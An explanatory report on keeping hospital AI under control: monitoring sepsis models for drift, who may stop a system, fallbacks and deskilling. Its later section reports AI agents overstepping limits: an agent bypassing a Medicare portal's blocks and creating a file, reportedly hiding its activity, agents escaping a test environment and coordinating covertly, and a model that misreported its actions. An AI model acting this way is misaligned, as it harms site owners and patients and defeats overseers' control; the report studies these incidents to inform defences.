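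The model probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor who already suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises and triggers an alert that gives her no new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis. The first large independent test at several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), came more than three years later and covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American systems. The new version beat the old one at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model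 caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC, old version to new | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Range across the four sites: 0.65–0.84 (old) to 0.82 (new) | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 (new) | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 (new) | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 (new) | 35 | 20% |

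The old version's AUROC at these sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new version is better, but most of its alerts are still false. Of every 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. The model caught 25 of them, missed 16 and flagged about 163 patients who didn't have it. These figures exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the model can't reliably score patients who meet the sepsis criteria within the first hour and have no blood count yet.

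In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, according to the paper, so published evidence of a fault doesn't by itself lead hospitals to stop using a system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without alerts, but the sites depended on the models for clinical care. If a large academic hospital can't do without its sepsis alerts for a planned study, it will probably struggle to do without them in an emergency.

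### How monitoring for drift works

A system that works well when a hospital buys it can get worse without anyone changing it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* attributes this decline, called drift, to changes in patients, treatments and preventive care. A hospital can also cause drift by switching to another laboratory.

At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that the algorithm became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the 2022 study of the decline, said it failed to prompt hundreds of these discussions, some of which might have spared patients unnecessary chemotherapy.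 An oncologist who gets no prompt can't tell from its absence that the algorithm has failed. A routine technical check found the problem, but Parikh says many institutions don't make such checks.

In the basic check, the hospital stores every prediction, waits for the outcome, calculates how often the model was right and compares the result with an earlier period. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a tool used by the US Veterans Health Administration, tracked six measures, including the share of true cases the algorithm caught and the share of its alarms that were right. It also separated the years before the pandemic from the pandemic itself, so that researchers could tell slow change from a sudden shock.

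A single measure can hide a model's decline. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found that the AUROC of some models predicting death after surgery barely moved, while the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms got drastically worse. This can happen when the outcome is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 surgical patients die, and a model flags 60 of them along with 240 survivors, so one alarm in five is correct. If the model later flags 540 survivors, only one alarm in ten is correct, but the share of survivors flagged has risen only from 2.4% to 5.5%, which hardly affects the AUROC.

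Waiting for outcomes also takes time. If a model predicts death within six months, the hospital learns about today's errors in six months. It can get an earlier warning by monitoring the model's inputs and the number of alerts. If alerts suddenly halve, a data feed has probably broken. A model can also look more accurate because doctors act on its alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that researchers use to judge the alert.

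The hospital also has to decide how bad a result must be before it acts. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring. However, thresholds for action and what to do when a threshold is crossed were poorly standardised, and there was little evidence from systems in routine use.

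The threshold for an investigation is hard to set. Suppose 5% of the prescription agent's dose proposals are normally wrong, a pharmacist audits 100 a week, and the hospital investigates if she finds ten or more errors. Chance alone will produce a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or roughly once every eight months. But if the error rate doubles to 10%, she will find ten or more errors in only about 55% of weeks, so the hospital could easily miss the change for a week or two. If she audits 400 a week and the hospital investigates if she finds 30 or more errors, she has about a 96% chance of catching the doubling in the first week. At four minutes per proposal, the larger audit takes 27 hours a week instead of seven.

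Few hospitals can spare the time it takes to check AI models. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The test of the sepsis model suggests he was too pessimistic about large academic centres, though the test took 16 researchers. Text generators are even harder to monitor. A team at Mass General Brigham in Boston tested a tool for finding genetics literature and got different answers when it asked the same question several times in a short period.

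### Pooling reports of errors

Some faults are too rare for one hospital to recognise. If an AI that reads scans fails on one unusual type, each hospital may see the failure once a year and put it down to bad luck. The American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced on 25 August that it was extending its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. Clinicians and hospitals have used this free, confidential service since 1972 to report problems with medical devices. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

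ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not be representative, but it is worrying that 35% weren't sure, because most respondents' jobs include knowing about such errors.

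Voluntary reports can reveal a fault but not how common it is, because nobody counts the times the system worked or the errors that went unreported. ECRI ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among the threats to patient safety in 2026, according to Heath (2026). Measuring performance directly would help. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that it was looking for hospitals to take part and that the first AI reports had arrived, but he gave no timetable.

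### Who may stop it?

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions, which different people can make: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. In the invented hospital, any pharmacist could block a renewal, the duty pharmacist could halt the agent, and only the medicines committee could restart it.

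It makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it, but only if a mistaken stop does little harm. Most patients can wait a day for a repeat prescription while someone checks a false alarm. But stopping an image reader that moves probable brain bleeds to the top of the queue may, at night, delay treatment for the next patient with a bleed. For that system, the hospital might let a nurse or technician report the fault but leave the decision to stop it to the radiologist on call, provided the radiologist answers within minutes.

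Formal authority to stop the AI isn't enough if staff are afraid to use it. A junior pharmacist who halts the agent at two in the morning creates extra work for the next shift, and she may have to explain herself if the alarm was false. But if she leaves a faulty agent running, the blame may fall on the vendor. The hospital can reduce this pressure by writing down the signs that justify a stop and promising not to punish anyone who acts on them. It can also count false stops, because having none may mean that staff are waiting too long.

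### Does the stop work?

A hospital can fairly easily stop an AI program that runs on its own server. However, most hospitals with generative AI use another company's model, which often runs in that company's data centre. The hospital can't shut down the vendor's computers, but it can cut off the AI agent's access to the hospital's computers. The agent may then keep running in the vendor's data centre.

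| What staff do | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's window | Staff no longer see its output | The agent keeps renewing prescriptions |
| Switch it to proposals only | Automatic renewals | Drafts, which someone still has to check |
| Revoke its login to the health record | Reading and changing the record | Orders already at the pharmacy |
| Block the connection to the vendor | All traffic with that vendor | Orders already at the pharmacy |
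| Ask the vendor to halt it | The program itself | Everything, until the vendor acts |

Revoking the login is usually the best choice for an agent, because the hospital can do it alone and, if the agent has its own login, it affects nothing else. If the agent shares a login with the system that sends laboratory results, revoking it will also stop the results. Similarly, blocking the connection to the vendor will cut off any other products the hospital needs that rely on that connection.

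An abrupt stop can also leave work half done. The agent may have cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet issued the new one, leaving her with neither. Staff need a list of unfinished tasks that they can get without the agent's help. Some models might resist being shut down, which would be a harder problem, but it is more likely that nobody on the night shift will know which login to revoke. A hospital can test its shutdown procedure by stopping the agent on a quiet afternoon and measuring how long it takes before the last order goes out.

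A less drastic option is to return to an earlier version. When the four health systems switched to the new sepsis model, they kept calculating the old model's scores in the background. A hospital that does this can compare the two and may be able to go back if an update fails, though the old sepsis model was worse than the new one.

### CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare

The best evidence on whether hospitals can work without their software comes from two failures in 2024 that didn't involve AI. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The company couldn't repair them over the internet, so someone had to go to each machine.

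Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, happened to be watching. They had built a system to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, by regularly checking whether hospitals' internet services responded. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759, or 34%, had disruptions that coincided with the update. The researchers then tried to identify what each of the 1,098 affected services did:

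| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 | Patient records, scans, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff schedules, printers, bill payment |
| Research | 58 | Trial databases |
| Irrelevant or unknown | 631 | Donation pages, software still in testing |

Of the hospital services whose recovery time could be measured from the address scans, 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The method tests hospital systems only from outside, so it can't show whether staff found a way around the problem or whether any patient was harmed. It also covers only hospitals that use Epic's electronic health record.

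In February 2024, a ransomware attack forced Change Healthcare offline and disrupted hospitals whose own computers were working. Change handles insurance claims and other transactions between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, and 94% reported financial harm while 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. These figures may be somewhat high, because the hospitals assessed their own losses while the association was asking the government for help. They still show that a hospital can lose an essential function because of a company whose systems it can't inspect or repair.

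Outages caused by deliberate attacks tend to last longer than the CrowdStrike outage did. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures after a successful attack. The 2017 WannaCry attack led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments in Britain's National Health Service, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. Staff can postpone paperwork for six hours but not for three weeks, so a plan that assumes a short outage will fail before three weeks are up.

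These outages only partly show how a hospital would cope with switching off its AI. Losing the whole health record is much worse than losing one AI tool, because staff who switch off the prescription agent can still read the drug list. In that respect, a hospital that got through July 2024 should manage. But neither outage tested whether staff would notice a faulty model, which is less obvious than a crashed computer because it keeps producing plausible output. Hospitals also did not have to decide whether to stop anything, because they had no choice. And the outages were too short to show what happens when staff have not practised a task for years.

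ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) ranks poor preparation for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among this year's hazards, behind the misuse of chatbots. The two problems will become harder to separate as hospitals hand more of their work to AI.

### One fault in many hospitals

The CrowdStrike update did so much damage because so many organisations received the same faulty file at the same time. Hospitals increasingly depend on a few AI products in a similar way. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version of Epic's sepsis model, and three products dominate ambient documentation.

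Suppose 100 hospitals each have their own AI system, and each system independently has a 1% chance of failing on any day. On average, one hospital has a failure each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 hospitals use the same system, with the same 1% chance of failing, each still has a failure every 100 days on average, but they all fail together. A hospital whose system fails alone can send patients to its neighbour or borrow a pharmacist, but hospitals that share a system would all need that help at once.

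Real systems fall between these extremes. The new sepsis model is trained separately at each site, so a change in Michigan's patients won't affect its accuracy in Cleveland. But all the sites share Epic's code, so a programming error in an update could reach them all. Hospitals with different documentation tools may also share a fault without knowing it if the vendors built their products on the same language model.

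Sharing a vendor has advantages too. A large company can afford more testing than a rural hospital, and it can correct a fault everywhere once someone finds it. Splitting the market among fifty small vendors would make simultaneous failures rarer but might make ordinary ones more common. The better remedy is to keep the shared product and stagger its updates. If a vendor updates five hospitals on Monday and the rest a week later, the five can discover a crash before the others install the update. A week won't necessarily be long enough to discover a slight drop in accuracy, which may take months of data to detect.

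National monitoring of hospital technology would also help. Tully and colleagues know of no American body, public or private, that can assess in near real time whether hospitals' essential technology is working. When several hospitals stop using the same product on the same night, each may not know that the others have stopped too.

### Do doctors keep their skills?

Switching off an AI tool is safe only if the staff can still do its work. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

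Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

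The researchers hadn't expected such a large effect. They told The Hospitalist that every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the decline, because other things also changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The 648 patients examined without AI after it arrived may also have been selected in a way that made them less likely to have adenomas, which would lower detection even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, including age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for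 everything.

The centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest declines. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable. The same pattern would also appear if some centres had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal.

A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't need laboratory confirmation.

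| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate was higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase.

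Norway's design is closer to what happens when a hospital switches its AI off, and the researchers planned it in advance. But it also lacked a comparison group that never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two results may not conflict, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. In an analysis that didn't adjust for differences between patients, the odds that an experienced Norwegian doctor found a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish range, adjusted for patients' age and sex, was 11% to 47% lower. AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, which suggests that they never relied on it much.

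Training new doctors with AI could even help them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors. On balance, the evidence justifies checking for deskilling but not assuming it. A hospital could have each doctor do some examinations without AI every month and track the results. Doctors might miss polyps in these examinations that the AI would have detected, so the hospital should keep the number small and give more of them to the doctors whom the AI helps least.

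Skill also matters less if there are too few people left to use it. A pharmacist may remember how to renew prescriptions by hand, but if the agent handles 300 a day and each would take her six minutes, the hospital would need almost four pharmacists to do the work.

### What a tested fallback contains

For the prescription agent, the fallback starts with a list of patients whose medicines are about to run out. If only the agent has this list, stopping it will leave some patients to run out of tablets without anyone noticing. The hospital can have the health record produce the list every night, covering the next seven days. It should keep a read-only copy on a separate system and print the most urgent part, because the fault that stops the agent may also take down the health record.

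If the hospital can find only two of the four pharmacists it needs, they can manage about 160 of the 300 daily renewals. They should start with drugs that are dangerous to interrupt, such as blood thinners, insulin and epilepsy medicines. For low-risk drugs, the medicines committee could agree beforehand to extend prescriptions for a short standard period without individual review, if the law allows it. These measures would get the hospital through a weekend. For a three-week outage, it needs agreements with other hospitals or an agency, and those hospitals shouldn't all depend on the same AI agent.

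Drills show whether any of this works. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for downtime and that errors become more likely during it, so a real emergency is a bad time for a first attempt. A useful drill takes place on an ordinary night with whoever is on duty. Someone tells the duty pharmacist that the agent has started doubling doses and records how long she takes to stop it, whether she can find the list, and how many renewals the team completes by morning. A hospital can begin with one clinic and have a second team ready to take over if patients are at risk.

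Restarting the agent needs its own rule, because the pressure to restart it will grow with every hour of manual work. The person who approves the restart shouldn't be the one whose budget pays for the extra pharmacists. Before approving it, they should know what caused the fault and have evidence that the repaired version handles the cases that went wrong. The agent can then run without acting on its decisions while pharmacists keep doing the work, so the hospital can compare its decisions with theirs. Next, it can make proposals that a pharmacist must approve, and only later send renewals by itself. If nobody can find the cause, the hospital may have to keep the agent in the proposal stage or retire it.

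Meanwhile, someone has to check what the agent did before it was stopped. Suppose an update removed the kidney check nine days ago. At 300 renewals a day, 2,700 patients may have the wrong drug or dose at home, and reviewing their renewals at four minutes each would take 180 hours. If the log recorded the software version and blood results behind every decision, the hospital could search for patients with poor kidney function and might have only 150 to call first. The hospital should also tell the vendor and ECRI what it found, since other hospitals with the same update may not have noticed. If the tool writes documentation, the review has to include the notes it drafted, because an invented allergy will stay in the patient's record after the tool is off.

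## Have AI agents already acted outside their limits in health systems?

An AI agent has broken into part of a national health system's website at least once. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. As far as anyone knows, it reached no patient records. There is much weaker evidence that a hospital's own agent has gone beyond its role. The closest case is a meeting assistant in Ontario that emailed patients' details to too many people.

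### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had given an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, the ordinary research task of finding information on public spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that publishes health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which belongs to another agency, Services Australia.

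Researchers normally use this portal to look up aggregated figures. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent bypassed these blocks and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some accounts date this to 18 June and others to 19 June. Both can be right, because it happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or left itself a way back in. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file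 names. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the Medicare system itself had not been compromised.

Two more alarming claims are harder to confirm. ICT&health, a Dutch publication, reports that the agent also took login credentials, which contradicts OpenAI's email. According to Bettelheim, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said the agent appeared to try to hide its activity. The agent's activity logs might settle both points, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them by late September.

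Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the site directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login. The agent might simply have followed those directions. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found it unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

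That doubt was reasonable on 25 September, before OpenAI's email to Services Australia became public. The email describes an agent that created a file on someone else's server, which goes well beyond following a link. Services Australia's own testers had also confirmed a vulnerability in the portal. The site may also have been badly set up, but that wouldn't give visitors permission to do this.

### Why did it take so long to find out?

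OpenAI discovered the breach because of a different incident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had looked into an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

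OpenAI then searched through billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and found the Medicare breach among them.

| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the email |
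| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

Nobody noticed the incident for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew about it for another four before telling the Australian government. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

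According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A complete account is useful, but the portal remained vulnerable while OpenAI prepared it.

Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. A small hospital would probably be worse off than a national agency with a 24-hour security centre. It would have to rely on a company, possibly one it has no contract with, to discover the problem, decide to report it and find a contact address that someone monitors.

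### What has changed since

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and that the company should have responded better. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access.

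Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the AI developer Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach until it looked.

Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that they acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, named the unintended actions of AI agents as a new source of threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

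On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that can penalise companies that don't report incidents rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

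The plan has large gaps. Infobae notes that the government's statement doesn't define what counts as a model acting out of control, so the disagreement over definitions could soon have legal consequences. The government has also not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but the police told a parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

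### Other health sites

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab in San Francisco, searched public records of web activity for traces of similar agents. Its first report, published on 23 September, describes attempts to break into three websites after ordinary requests for data failed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) says that none of the agents' tasks was related to hacking.

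One of the three sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 20 and 21 June, agents looking for pharmaceutical data ran into the site's defences, then obtained the data file from another of the institute's servers. The file was public, but the agents bypassed controls that the institute uses to keep automated visitors out. The other two sites belonged to a university library in New Mexico and Data USA, which publishes American government data. Transluce linked the activity at the institute and Data USA to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

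Marles had said that contact between OpenAI's agents and the institute appeared "entirely normal". Transluce agrees that the information was public, but visitors do not normally look for weaknesses in a site after it has refused a request.

In a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had used aggressive methods on many American government sites, including that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Both hacking attempts in the report failed, and neither targeted a health site. According to ICT&health, an automated program tried to submit a query to a public CDC statistics service on 18 July. It accepted the terms of use, though it isn't clear on whose behalf, and got an error message a second later.

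The Mayo Clinic is the only hospital named in connection with these agents. ICT&health reports that a different group of investigators, Asymmetric Security, found signs that agents had explored the clinic's website and more than 50 others. The clinic said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to its systems or data.

Transluce found no successful break-in among the attempts it identified, and its first report included few hostile requests. But its data include only activity that left public traces, and the agents had tried to register an account with one of the web services they used, which would have let them make their requests private. Transluce therefore can't rule out successful break-ins that left no public trace. The Medicare breach isn't one of the three attempts in the first report, although it happened only a day or two before the activity at the institute.

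It is also uncertain who ran the agents. Transluce connects agents to OpenAI by comparing their targets, methods and timing, and is less confident about traces from before March 2026. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some of the activity, but it is still unclear who ran the rest.

### The meeting assistant in Ontario

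In 2024, a meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation, with no hacking involved. Bettelheim reports that it transcribed their discussion of seven patients and then emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

This did more known harm to patients' privacy than the Medicare breach, which is not known to have exposed any patient. Yet the assistant didn't get around any refusal. People use such tools to join meetings, transcribe them and send out summaries. The assistant sent the notes to everyone on an outdated list, whereas a human secretary would probably have realised that they contained medical details and asked who should receive them.

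The remedies are simple and don't require understanding how the AI works. The hospital could remove people from recurring invitations when they leave, have someone check who has joined before the doctors discuss patients, and block meeting assistants it hasn't approved.

### Malfunction, misuse or loss of control?

The three questions about intent, authority and the ability to stop an agent in time give different answers for these cases.

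| Case | Did a person intend or knowingly risk the harm? | Did the agent exceed its authority? | Could anyone stop it in time? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | No sign of intent; knowing risk is unproven | Yes | No, nobody noticed for almost eight weeks | Malfunction and loss of control |
| Attempts that Transluce identified | No sign of intent | Yes, at several sites | Apparently, once OpenAI noticed | Malfunction, with loss of control while nobody was watching |
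| Ontario meeting assistant | No sign of intent | Yes for the hospital, though it did its usual job | Only if someone had noticed it before it sent the email | Passive loss of control |

The hardest of these judgements is whether OpenAI knowingly risked the Medicare breach. OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet. If staff had already seen such agents break into websites and let them carry on, the breach would be close to misuse. But the alert they dismissed came on 27 June, more than a week after the breach, so it isn't evidence of what they knew beforehand. Transluce's traces go back to March, but outsiders found them months later.

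Some evidence suggests that OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of agents had been using a German wiki to communicate. Their activity ended abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, which researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. According to Help Net Security, thousands of similar requests elsewhere stopped on the same day. But similar activity appeared again as late as 16 September, so either the shutdown didn't last or it didn't cover every agent.

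None of this meets the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could apparently regain control easily. The Medicare case does meet the definition that suits a hospital, because nobody responsible for the agent or the portal could have corrected or stopped it in time. The loss of control was partly active, because the agent overcame the portal's limits, and partly passive, because OpenAI had the means to watch its agent but didn't use them well enough.

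No account suggests that the Medicare agent carried on after someone told it to stop. Some models did not follow instructions to stop in laboratory tests, although those tests are very different from use in a hospital.

The Ontario case fits the labels less well. The assistant worked as its makers intended, so this was not a malfunction in the usual sense. The doctors could have removed the tool from the meeting but didn't, so the hospital lost control of its patients' information more than of the software. The loss was small and short, but nobody could undo it after the email had reached 65 inboxes.

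### Careless operators or determined agents?

A sceptic could say that OpenAI ran an agent with weak safeguards and didn't monitor it, and that the agent found an old, badly protected website. That would explain the Medicare case without any general claim about AI. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, has asked for the portal's data to move to a newer government platform with better protection. On this view, the remedy is to repair the websites and supervise the tests.

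There is good evidence that AI agents have already acted outside their limits in health systems. The Medicare breach and the July incident both involved internal models with fewer safeguards than publicly available ones, so they are poor evidence of how often commercial products would do the same. OpenAI reports that its delay in notifying a government fell from 84 days to 48 hours when it introduced real-time monitoring.

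But the sceptical account doesn't explain why an agent researching medicine spending broke into anything. When a site refuses a request from an ordinary program that downloads statistics, the program reports an error. It may try again, but it doesn't look for another way in. The agents that Transluce traced looked for other ways into several unrelated sites while working on unrelated tasks, so one faulty portal can't be the whole cause. The other improper access that Kwon described also shows the limit of monitoring, because the agent had still got in even though OpenAI reported it faster.

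OpenAI's later models seem to have a related problem. According to ICT&health, the company suspended the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, reportedly because internal tests showed that it didn't meet OpenAI's standards for staying within set limits and accurately reporting its actions.

An agent can be goal-directed in this sense without wanting power or freedom. By OpenAI's account, the Medicare agent deleted nothing and didn't establish ongoing access. It kept trying to finish its task when it should have given up, which is much less than the power-seeking that Uuk and colleagues looked for in their review. Such persistence could still be dangerous in a hospital, where a refusal often protects a patient.

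Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common this behaviour is. The company reviewed billions of runs, and even if only one in a hundred million had gone this far, two billion runs would have produced 20 cases. A behaviour that rare might never appear in a single hospital. But most of the runs may never have been blocked by a rule. Hospital computer systems routinely block requests, so the rate that matters there is how often an agent breaks a rule that keeps it from its goal.

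The two explanations are compatible, and the Medicare breach probably needed both causes. The agent wouldn't have broken in if containment had kept it from reaching the portal or if it had accepted the first refusal. Hospitals can't retrain a vendor's model, so they have to work mainly on containment. But blaming the breach only on bad security shouldn't reassure them, since many hospitals also have old systems and too few people to watch them.

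### Has a hospital's own agent done this?

In the Medicare case, an outside agent with no business relationship with Services Australia got into a statistics portal, not a system that doctors use to treat patients. None of these cases shows a hospital-approved agent changing a prescription, opening records it had no reason to see or otherwise exceeding its role. The Ontario assistant operated in a hospital meeting, but it joined through a calendar invitation, and Bettelheim presents it as an example of unauthorised activity.

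The lack of cases is weak evidence that hospital agents stay within their limits. Hospitals have only recently begun to use agents, and ECRI's survey suggests that AI errors may go unrecognised.

The two kinds of incident also need different defences. A hospital can't switch off a stranger's agent, but it can repair its public websites, keep sensitive files off them, and publish a security contact that someone checks even at night. With its own agent, it can limit the agent's permissions, record its actions and revoke its login.

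A breach would be harder to spot if the agent broke a rule and still got the right answer. Suppose the prescription agent needs a recent kidney test before it can renew a woman's tablets, and the only result is at another clinic, whose system refuses the request. An agent that behaved like the one in Australia might get the result anyway. The dose would be correct, and a pharmacist who checked the renewal would approve it. The hospital would have to search the log for refused requests and check what the agent did next to discover the breach.

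## How do aviation, power and water keep people in control of fast automation?

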